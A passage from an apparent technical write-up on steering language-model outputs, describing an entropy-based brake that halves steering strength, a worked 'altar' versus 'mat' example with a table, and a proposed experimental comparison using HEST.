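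The program could keep words like "marquee" out of the text by applying the brake before writing the token. If the new entropy is too high, it halves the steering strength and runs the same token again. Each attempt requires another partial run of the model, and this brake can undo steering that was working. In the earlier three-token example, where steering toward "altar" competes with "mat", a brake set at 0.5 nats would behave as follows.

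| Strength | Probability of "altar" | Entropy (nats) | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 0.61 | Halve the strength |
| 2.5 | 18% | 0.55 | Halve the strength |
| 1.25 | 6% | 0.31 | Accept |

The brake ends at a strength where "altar" has hardly any chance, although it was the most likely word at the start. If the program had begun at a strength of 8, where nearly all the probability is on "altar", the brake would have accepted that strength at once. A brake that only limits entropy can therefore favour both very weak and very strong steering.

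A brake could first be tested on HEST with little extra computation, because HEST already computes the next-token distribution before and after every edit. Comparing the two entropies would show how often an edit flattens the distribution, and whether those edits are the ones that make correct answers wrong. A full test would compare a fixed steering strength, a trigger alone, a brake alone, and both together on open-ended text. All four should apply the same average amount of steering, as in Alvi and colleagues' control, because a brake may improve coherence merely by steering less.
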